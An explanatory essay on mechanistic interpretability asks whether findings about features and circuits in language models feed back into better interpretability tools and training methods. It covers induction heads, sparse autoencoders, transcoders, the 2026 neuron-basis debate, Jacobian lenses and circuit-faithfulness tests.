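# Can mechanistic interpretability findings improve interpretability tools and training methods?

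## Features, circuits and what a feedback loop requires

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains how a trained neural network computes its outputs by examining its internal parts and the connections between them. It is needed because developers design the training process but don't specify what the network learns from it. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights, often billions of them, until its predictions are good, but it doesn't produce a description of the method the network has ended up with. Testing a model from outside shows what it does on the inputs that someone thought to try, while mechanistic work examines the computation itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes mechanistic work as expensive and often incomplete, but also as the approach that can support the strongest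 claims about why a model behaves as it does.

### How a transformer computes

Most of this research concerns the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the current position into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

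Each layer has two parts. Attention layers move information between positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process information within a position, as Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, summarise the division. If h is the residual stream that enters a layer, then, leaving aside a step that rescales the vector, the stream that comes out is

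h + Attn(h) + MLP(h + Attn(h)).

Each part only adds to the stream, so the stream's value at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the earlier parts have written. This lets researchers work out how much each part contributed. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) developed this view in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and likened the stream to a communication channel. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. A single attention head often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to separate subspaces and never interact. A head's output stays in the stream unless a later part cancels it.

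An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at that position and at every earlier one. The dot product is large when the two vectors point the same way, and the head turns these scores into attention weights that add up to one. It then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head reads from, while the values and the output matrix determine what it adds to the stream. An MLP multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, called neurons. It applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, then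 multiplies the result by a second matrix to bring it back to the width of the stream.

### Features, probes and interventions

Early researchers studied neurons one at a time, but many neurons respond to several concepts with no obvious connection. Researchers therefore turned to features. A feature is a property of the input or of the planned output that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations (the values its parts take for a given input). A common explanation for neurons that respond to several concepts is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Researchers train small networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate these directions.

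A researcher can test whether activations contain information about some property by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, because information in one layer may not affect any later layer.

Testing whether an activation affects a model's output requires an intervention. Ablation removes an activation or a whole component, while activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", and the same sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome". A researcher copies one activation from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer switches to "Rome", that activation helped determine the city. If the answer doesn't change, that doesn't rule out a causal role, because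 the model may carry the same information along another path.

A circuit is a set of connected internal components that together perform an identifiable computation. It can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are attention heads, MLPs or features and whose edges show how information flows between them. Definitions vary in strictness. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) requires a circuit to be sufficient to produce the behaviour, while Barez and colleagues require only that its parts jointly contribute to it. It matters which of these a study has established, because editing components that merely contribute may leave much of the behaviour in place.

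### Induction heads as an example of composition

The best-studied circuit in language models consists of two attention heads in different layers. It continues patterns that appeared earlier in the text. Given a sequence "A B … A", it raises the probability that B comes next, whatever A and B are. Elhage and colleagues discovered it in 2021 in small transformers with attention layers but no MLPs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then looked for it in larger models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

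1. At the position of B, a previous-token head attends one place back, to A. It copies A's identity into a subspace of the residual stream at B's position. That position now holds two pieces of information: "this token is B" and "preceded by A".
2. When A appears again later in the text, an induction head in a later layer forms a query there that encodes A.
3. The induction head computes its keys from the "preceded by" subspace. The key at B's position therefore encodes A and matches the query, so attention goes to B and not to the first A.
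4. The induction head's value and output matrices carry B's identity to the current position and raise the logit for B.

The induction head depends on the previous-token head through what Elhage and colleagues call key composition, or K-composition: the later head's key matrix reads from a subspace that an earlier head wrote to. The algebra is short. The induction head's raw score between the current position i and an earlier position j is xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ, where x is the residual stream and W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. Part of xⱼ is the previous-token head's output, which is approximately W_O W_V xⱼ₋₁, with W_O and W_V that head's output and value matrices. Substituting gives a term

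xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V) xⱼ₋₁,

which compares the current token with the token before position j. Without the previous-token head this term vanishes, and the induction head has nothing to match on even though its own weights are intact. The same reasoning explains why ordinary one-layer transformers do not develop induction heads: they have no earlier head to supply the keys.

Knowing the circuit also lets researchers predict a model's errors. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after induction heads formed. The model became better at completing "Dursleys", a name it had already seen, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

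Their larger claim was that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they measured as the improvement in prediction between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Across 34 transformers, the models with more than one layer acquired most of this ability in a narrow window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and induction heads appeared in the same window. Because the shared timing could be a coincidence or have a common cause, the team also ablated heads. In small attention-only models, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, and they describe the evidence there as mainly correlational. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, a later study of how these heads form, notes that little was still known about why a model develops several of them and how they depend on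 one another.

### From a finding to a loop

A finding like this can be used to improve interpretability tools or the way models are built and trained. Chris Olah recalls in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) that when he and his co-authors published the 2021 framework, they had no way to extract features from a model. Once such tools existed, Olah could restate the framework in terms of features. For training, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that studying how a model processes particular examples could guide the choice of training data, and that seeing which functions a large model has learned could help developers transfer them to a smaller one. These were mostly prospects at the time. A year later, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey of models trained to reason at length, still listed systematically turning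 mechanistic insights into better reinforcement-learning algorithms as an overarching challenge.

The two uses could also reinforce each other. Better tools would produce findings that improve training, and the improved training might produce models that are easier to study, making the tools more productive again. Whether this happens in practice is an empirical question, and is harder to answer than whether interpretability is useful.

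Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the answer, argues explicitly for connecting interpretability to training. Its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* contrasts ordinary "open loop" training, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the setup and start again, with "closed-loop" control, in which they observe what the model is learning and correct it along the way. Goodfire expects each improvement in interpretability to lead to better training methods. It also acknowledges that the meaning of a model's components drifts during training, so tools can become outdated, and that using a tool in training may make it less reliable as an independent check afterwards.

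The claim at issue here is that the loop is reinforcing, meaning that one round of findings, tools and training makes the next round easier or more productive. Closed-loop control in the sense above can exist without this. A thermostat, for example, measures and corrects a room's temperature, but doing so does not improve the thermostat.

A single successful application does not show that a feedback loop exists. Imagine a team that finds a feature which is active when a model invents citations. The team uses the feature to remove bad training examples, and the next model invents fewer citations. This is a real benefit, but the new model may represent invented citations differently. The team would then have to train new extraction tools, search again and verify the result again, with as much work as before. Even ten such projects would not form a loop, which requires the first project to produce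 something that helps with the second, such as a tool that still works on the new model or a new model whose parts are easier to tell apart. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) credits induction heads with influencing the design of Mamba, a non-transformer language-model architecture, but an architecture that performs better is not necessarily easier to interpret.

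### Three tests

Claims about feedback from interpretability need to pass three tests, which concern causation, baselines and carry-over to the next round.

The causation test is whether the finding caused the improvement. Orgad and colleagues build this into their definition of actionable research, which counts only decisions "that would not have been taken otherwise". A claim can fail this test because the finding was misleading. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on the study of training, gives the example of neurons in image classifiers that respond to one class of object. They looked like a promising route to interpretability until later work showed that they were left over from early training. The paper describes most mechanistic work as "fundamentally descriptive" and treats induction heads as a success story, because researchers confirmed the link between mechanism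 and behaviour throughout training and across settings.

A finding can also be correct without contributing to any improvement in tools or training. Developers may arrive at a change by trial and error and then describe it in mechanistic language, or the same change may help just as much when applied to a randomly chosen component. Barez and colleagues point out that even a causally verified mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

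An experiment by Olsson and colleagues provides good evidence of causation because it tested a prediction that followed from the proposed mechanism and could have failed. If induction heads need keys that carry information about the preceding token, an architecture that supplies such keys directly should make the second layer unnecessary. The team let each head blend the key at every position with the key one position back, in a proportion the head learned during training. One-layer models then acquired the in-context learning they had previously lacked, and deeper models acquired it earlier.

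The baseline test is whether the method beats an alternative that ignores the model's internals. Interpretability researchers have often compared their methods only with one another, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve". They want comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning on ordinary measures such as accuracy, along with checks that the model keeps its unrelated abilities. They cite AxBench, a benchmark for controlling language models' outputs, on which prompting and fine-tuning often did better than interpretability methods. The methods compared should also have similar resources. If a probe needed ten thousand labelled examples, it should be compared with a model fine-tuned on those same examples. A method can pass the causation test and fail this one if the finding did produce the gain but a well-written prompt would have produced a larger one.

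The carry-over test is whether the gain makes the next round easier. Suitable evidence would be that a comparable finding in the next model takes less researcher time or computing, or that a tool transfers to that model without retraining. Orgad and colleagues propose a similar check of whether circuits and features found in one model transfer to others "without requiring rediscovery".

The evidence from induction heads is mixed on this point. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* states that similar circuits recur across models and scales. But Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, can produce the same copying behaviour through a different mechanism, with an earlier head passing along the position of a token's previous occurrence and the induction head shifting that position forward by one. The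 behavioural test for an induction head, which uses a repeated sequence of random tokens, works for both mechanisms, but a wiring diagram from a model that uses one could be wrong for a model that uses the other.

A second round of research may also go faster for reasons that don't depend on what the first round found, such as cheaper computing, a larger team or AI agents that run the experiments. Measuring how much the first round helped requires comparing the time the second round took with the time it would have taken without the first round's findings, tools and models.

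## How findings about features changed the tools that extract them

The best-known neuron with apparently unrelated meanings, in an image classifier called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons made individual neurons seem like a poor guide to a network's concepts. Much of the field came to accept superposition as the explanation, and it suggested a tool for recovering the concepts another way. Researchers have spent years fixing that tool's flaws, and in late 2026 several of them argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the neurons that had inspired it.

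### Superposition in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied superposition in networks small enough to analyse completely. Three features in two dimensions are enough to illustrate the idea.

Three features can share two dimensions if each has a direction of length one, with 120 degrees between any two. The network stores an input by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by the feature's strength. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction. The dot product of two different directions is cos 120° = −0.5, so a feature active at strength 1 adds −0.5 to the readings of the other two. If only one feature is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, turns these into the correct values,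 1, 0 and 0. If two features are active at strength 1, each has a reading of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the absent one has a reading of −1, which the ReLU sets to zero. The output still shows which two features are present, but at half their true strength. If all three are active at strength 1, the vectors cancel and every reading is 0.

Superposition is useful when features are sparse, meaning rarely active, because sparse features seldom occur together. Suppose each of three features is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more then occur together in about 0.03% of inputs. A network that represented only two of the features would go wrong on 1% of inputs, over thirty times as often.

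### Sparse autoencoders and their repairs

If an activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a large set, researchers can try to recover the set. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with two steps. An encoder turns the activation vector a into a long list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and a decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction â. Training minimises

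‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

where the first part is the reconstruction error and λ sets how heavily the second part penalises activity. The directions have a fixed length, because otherwise the SAE could escape the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the index of the company's interpretability research, records the method's rise: in October 2023 the team extracted interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, and by May 2024 it had done so from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

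The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how strongly features are active. Suppose a feature's true strength is 1. The SAE's estimate f minimises (1 − f)² + λf, and setting the derivative, −2(1 − f) + λ, to zero gives f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2 the estimate is 0.9, a tenth too low even though the SAE has found the right direction. Weak activations lose a larger share of their strength because the same amount is subtracted from each. A true strength of 0.15 becomes 0.05, and anything below 0.1 becomes zero.

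This shrinkage led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to two new designs in 2024. A gated SAE computes whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is, and penalises only the first computation. A JumpReLU SAE gives each feature a threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Its penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths, so in the example the loss is (1 − f)² + λ for any f above zero, and the best active value is f = 1. A small change in f usually leaves the count the same, so the team had to approximate the count's gradient for training.

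Researchers found another flaw, feature absorption, by checking whether features fired wherever their labels implied they should. An SAE might have a feature for words beginning with S that fires on most such words but not on "short". This can happen because absorption lowers the loss. Suppose the network represents "short" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, "begins with S" and "the word short". If the SAE uses a separate feature for each direction, the penalty is 2λ. If it uses a single feature along the diagonal, with strength √2, the penalty is only about 1.41λ for the same reconstruction. The general feature then doesn't fire on "short", and a researcher who relies on it misses some of the words it should cover. Penalizing the number of active features fixes shrinkage but not absorption, and may make absorption worse, because the incentive grows when the comparison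 becomes 2λ against λ.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after nested dolls, address this by training several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next. For example, the first thousand features must reconstruct the activations by themselves, and so must the first four thousand, and so on. The smallest dictionary can't hold a feature for every word, so its "begins with S" feature has to fire on "short" too. The nesting makes reconstruction somewhat less accurate.

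These repairs pass the causation test easily, because each new design follows from a diagnosis of what went wrong. But researchers reached those diagnoses mostly by studying SAEs themselves, and much less by using what they had learned about language models from SAEs. Shrinkage comes from the SAE's loss and would occur with any network. Absorption also requires concepts that nest inside one another, but researchers didn't need SAEs to discover that language has many of these.

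### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE lists the features present at one point in a network. It doesn't show how the features in one layer produce those in the next, because an MLP lies between them and its nonlinear function makes the effect of one feature depend on the others. A transcoder replaces the MLP. It computes a sparse list of feature strengths from the MLP's input and uses them to predict the MLP's output.

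The gain is that connections between features become easy to calculate. Suppose an early transcoder feature has strength fᵢ and writes direction dᵢ to the residual stream, while a later feature reads the stream along direction eⱼ. The early feature's direct contribution to the later one is

fᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ).

The dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights, so a researcher can compute it once for all inputs. Contributions also travel between token positions through attention heads, and these too become linear if the researcher holds the attention weights at their values for the prompt. An attribution graph is the resulting diagram for one prompt, with active features as nodes and contributions as edges. Anthropic published the method in March 2025, alongside a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from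 Dallas through features for Texas to features that promote "Austin". Because the attention weights were fixed, the graph could not show why a head attended where it did. Four months later, Kamath and colleagues partly addressed this by tracing attention scores back to features.

Transcoders introduced a problem of their own, because they are trained to match a layer's output and can do so through a different computation. For example, a transcoder may memorise a common input where the original layer applies a general rule. Anthropic published a toy model of this failure in July 2025. An attribution graph can therefore be wrong about the model even when it describes the transcoders accurately, so researchers need to check it with interventions on the model itself. The graphs were also incomplete. Anthropic reported that its replacement model, which uses transcoders in place of the MLPs, agreed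 with the original's most likely next token about half the time, and that the graphs gave satisfying insight for around a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

### What the reconstructions left out

The same problem affects SAEs, and for a while the usual way of reporting results hid it. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, interpretability researcher Bushnaq (2024) estimated the lost performance in terms of training compute. When a good SAE's reconstruction replaces the residual stream at a single layer, the model usually predicts text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The best result Bushnaq knew of was an OpenAI SAE for GPT-4 with 16 million features, which kept the equivalent of about a tenth of the training compute. These figures are approximate because they are extrapolated from scaling curves.

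Papers had more often reported "loss recovered", which compares the SAE with deleting the activations altogether. One reply in the thread shows how this measure can make an SAE look better than it is. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2, deleting the activations raises it to 13, and using the SAE raises it to 3. The SAE has then recovered 10/11 of the loss, or 91%, even though a model with a loss of 3 is much weaker than one with a loss of 2.

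Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied to Bushnaq that SAEs might still be useful despite this, and his team tested the idea. The team trained probes to detect harmful intent in user prompts and tried them on kinds of prompts absent from the training data. In the results, published in March 2025, simple linear probes on the raw activations did very well. Probes built on SAE features did worse, and SAEs trained specially on chat data closed only about half of the gap. SAEs therefore failed the baseline test from the previous section. The team cut back its work on SAEs, and Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* later described a wider turn from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems with measurable progress.

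A feature can also look meaningful without reflecting anything the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that SAEs, probes and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a neuroscience experiment in which standard statistical analysis of a dead salmon's brain scan produced apparent signs of social emotion. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something learned, unless the same procedure fails on a network with random weights.

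SAEs remain in use. Anthropic was still developing new variants in June 2026, and Neuronpedia, a public library of interpretability data, hosts a large set of SAEs and transcoders that Google DeepMind trained for its Gemma 3 models. But the setbacks encouraged researchers to question the assumptions behind SAEs.

### Decomposing weights instead of activations

One of those assumptions is that a network's features form a dictionary. Bushnaq's counterexample is a hypothetical model that represents a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional space of attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, while others read the furriness direction to compute whether an animal might trouble somebody with allergies. A dictionary would therefore need both animals and attributes. But each set accounts for the whole activation vector on its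 own, so a dictionary that contains both at full strength adds up to twice the activation.

If a researcher describes a vector in terms of animals, the circuits that store animal facts have tidy diagrams, but a circuit that reads "size" has a thousand small connections. Describing the vector in terms of attributes simplifies the "size" circuit and complicates the animal-fact circuits. Splitting the strength evenly between animals and attributes makes every circuit look messy. Improving the SAE's loss can't help, because different circuits use different descriptions of the same vector. Bushnaq guesses that such cases are common.

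Parameter decomposition starts from the weights for this reason. It looks for simple components that add up to the network's original weights, with only a few mattering on any given input. Later versions split every weight matrix into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction, then train the method by removing pieces it has marked as unnecessary and checking that the output is preserved. The features are the directions that the remaining pieces read and write, so "elephant" and "furry" can both appear. Early demonstrations used toy networks, and applications to language models are recent. Bushnaq posted a link to work on interpreting language-model parameters in May 2026 and a first exploration of fine-tuning with the method in June.

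### The 2026 case for neurons

Other researchers returned to studying neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the field had misread its founding examples, several of which Nick Cammarata had helped to find. He now works at Goodfire, whose *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* had called SAEs the most successful kind of interpreter model so far. Goodfire has since deprecated its SAE demo and API.

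The original evidence included a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons, apparently so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the right kind. In Cammarata's account, the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share.

Cammarata tested superposition more strongly by retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of them were in versions with ordinary architectural improvements, the same size and the same training data. Across versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, the smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. Superposition predicts instead that smaller networks should pack unrelated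 things together more tightly.

For language models, the essay relies on rougher audits. Modern MLP neurons can take positive or negative values, and Cammarata treats each sign, or pole, separately. In Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained. Much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons extending from one concept to neighbouring ones. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had rated about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The two results are hard to compare because the models, the explaining tools and what was counted all changed between the studies. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activations.

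*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, tested the claim on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of the model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected experts raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of the neurons the team studied had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the rest.

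AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues also removed a neuron's strong activations and substituted ones predicted from its description. The substitutes repaired 73% of the repairable damage from the removal. This second result is more persuasive because random text makes an easy contrast, whereas the substitution shows that the description captures much of what the rest of the model uses from the neuron.

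Two posts from the Anthropic Fellows Program followed in November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute as well as what makes them fire. When a neuron fires, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron is active both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" both times, although its inputs alone make it look like a mix of unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented something related to the fact.

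The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), examined whether this is useful in practice. Neurons chosen for the purpose detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors. Neurons therefore have much the same difficulty as SAEs in beating baselines on detection, although they need no labels or extra training.

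### Objections to the neuron results

The 92% figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the pruning test on 23 models, allowing loss to rise by 2.9% and measuring how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, with the share falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose in every family of dense models (those without experts).

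| Dense family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Nobody can read 286,000 neurons per token, however clear each one is, but a particular behaviour may depend on far fewer. inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in 2025 that neuron circuits can be small and faithful. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about a hundred neurons are enough to control what a model does.

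The choice of model also improved Goodfire's number. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that runs on every token, which the pruning left untouched. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert as well, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if all of them were ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. *The Expert Strikes Back*, a study of twelve models, likewise found that units in mixture-of-experts models tend to respond to one concept, and more so when the router selects fewer experts. Some of the cleanness may therefore come from the architecture. Bushnaq's point about scale also applies, since a 2.9% rise can represent a lot of lost training in a strong model.

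testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results depend on which texts the researchers used. Interpretability matters most when a model does something unexpected, so the post asks for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a sensible baseline: an explanation should tell a researcher more than reading the prompt would.

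Others reject the essay's optimism altogether. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the debate. The report also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. His estimate could be right even if most neurons have a clear role, because describing each neuron falls far short of explaining how hundreds of thousands of them combine.

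The neuron results challenge only part of the superposition account. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of 32 layers, so about 459,000 neurons write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, and their output vectors cannot all be perpendicular. Even if every neuron has a single clear meaning, the stream must hold those meanings in overlapping directions, so tools that separate directions in the stream are still needed. The results challenge the narrower claim that superposition makes neurons unreadable, which was the main reason for replacing neurons with learned dictionaries.

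If it was wrong, years of work on fixing SAEs went partly into a problem created by choosing SAEs. SAEs did find features that affect behaviour, but researchers first had to train a new dictionary for each model, and often for each layer, whereas neurons can be studied without this extra training. By 9 November 2026, Neuronpedia had announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community. The availability of neurons matters for the carry-over test, although their descriptions still have to be written anew for each model.

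### The Jacobian lens and its successors

Some newer tools avoid dictionaries by translating activations into the model's own vocabulary. The oldest of these, the logit lens, takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the matrix that normally converts the final stream into token scores. This skips the remaining layers, and the readings are poor in early layers, where the model represents information differently than in the final layer.

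Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrected for this in July with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it records how a small change to the stream h at layer ℓ and position t would alter the final stream at the same position or a later one, t′. The team averages it over positions and a thousand prompts:

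J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

To read an activation, Gurnee and colleagues multiply it by J_ℓ, rescale the result and convert it into token scores as usual. They average J_ℓ over prompts because a derivative from one prompt mixes what an activation generally makes the model likely to say with effects specific to that prompt. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count proceeded, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

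The lens had two weaknesses, both reported when it was introduced. Its readings were noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and the basic version could name only concepts that fit in a single token. Other researchers soon tried to reduce the noise with the R-lens, which was meant to make readings from the early layers more faithful. It changed how the derivatives are computed, using layerwise relevance propagation, which divides responsibility for an output among the inputs layer by layer.

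The J++ lens, which Anthropic described in October 2026, came from the discovery of a flaw in how the J-lens averages derivatives. The J-lens gives every position equal weight, but the derivatives at some positions are very noisy. If 99 positions give a value of 1 and one gives −200, the average is about −1 and has the wrong sign. The J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It also uses the R-lens's method and filters out spurious tokens. In evaluations that Anthropic describes as preliminary, it surfaced the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either predecessor.

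The lens went through three versions in about three months, and its design helps explain this fast pace. The J++ lens still uses one matrix per layer, so it fits anywhere the J-lens did and researchers can compare the two directly. They can also use a shared benchmark, WorkspaceBench, which mischief (2026) recommends in *the logit lens zoo*, a guide to the many variants. Using the lens on a new model requires computing new matrices, but this takes only a set of prompts and no labels. Four months after the lens was published, Shone and Dunlap used it in research on a different question, to put neurons' output vectors into words.

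## How findings about circuits changed the tests for circuits

One of the first circuits that researchers mapped in detail contained parts that the usual test of importance misses, so they had to change how they check circuits.

### Finding a circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, such as "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed some juice to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured success as the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name, which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other.

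The search also needs a contrasting input that lacks the information the task depends on but is otherwise the same. The team used the same sentence templates with three unrelated names, so no name was repeated and there was no right answer. They then worked backwards from the output with a method they called path patching.

1. They copied one head's activation from the contrasting run into the original run, but let the change reach the logits only by routes that avoid other heads. Repeating this for every head revealed three that strongly favoured the correct name. These "name movers" attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.
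2. They looked for heads that affect where the name movers attend, and found four that steer attention away from the repeated name, "John".
3. They traced what those four heads read. It came from heads that detect the second "John", including induction heads.

The finished circuit has 26 attention heads. To check it, the team replaced the activations of all other heads with their averages over the contrasting sentences. They used averages instead of zeros because later layers may rely on a head's usual output. The logit difference fell to 3.10, or 87% of its original value. Researchers call this share the circuit's faithfulness. The team left the MLPs intact, and the model could not do the task without them, so the circuit is only part of the explanation.

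Wang and colleagues did use the circuit to predict a mistake. Since the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

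### Backup heads

Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, far less than expected if these heads supplied the answer. Path patching on the damaged model showed that other heads had taken over, and the team labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". Four had closely resembled name movers even before the removal, while the rest behaved in various ways, such as copying the subjects of clauses. The team suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but did not test this.

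This self-repair distorts ablation results. If a head contributes 3 units to the output, and backup heads supply an extra 2 units when a researcher ablates it, the output falls by only 1. That drop correctly measures what the network loses, but it understates the head's normal contribution by two-thirds. The backup heads are even harder to find, because removing one while the main head still works may change nothing.

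Measuring only a head's direct effect on the output, with all later heads held fixed, would give the full 3 units. But this method misses any head that works entirely through other heads, such as the ones that detect the second "John".

Backup heads also showed that a faithful circuit can be incomplete. Imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds one of them will measure perfect faithfulness and never learn about the other. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test: removing any set of heads K should affect the circuit C and the full model M alike. If F is the average logit difference, then

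|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K. In the imaginary model, removing the known circuit leaves C with nothing while M still works, so the test exposes the gap. A third test, minimality, checks that every head in the circuit matters once some other set of heads is gone.

Their own circuit did well when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets for which the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit was still missing some of the mechanism. With the completeness test, a finding about a model clearly improved the method for studying models, whereas most repairs to sparse autoencoders came from studying the autoencoders.

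### Faster estimates of causal effects

Patching each component separately requires a run of the model for each one. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch. Attribution patching avoids this by assuming that the output responds in a straight line. If the contrasting input changes an activation by δ, the estimated effect on the output measure M is

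∇M · δ,

where ∇M is the gradient of M with respect to that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass provide estimates for every component.

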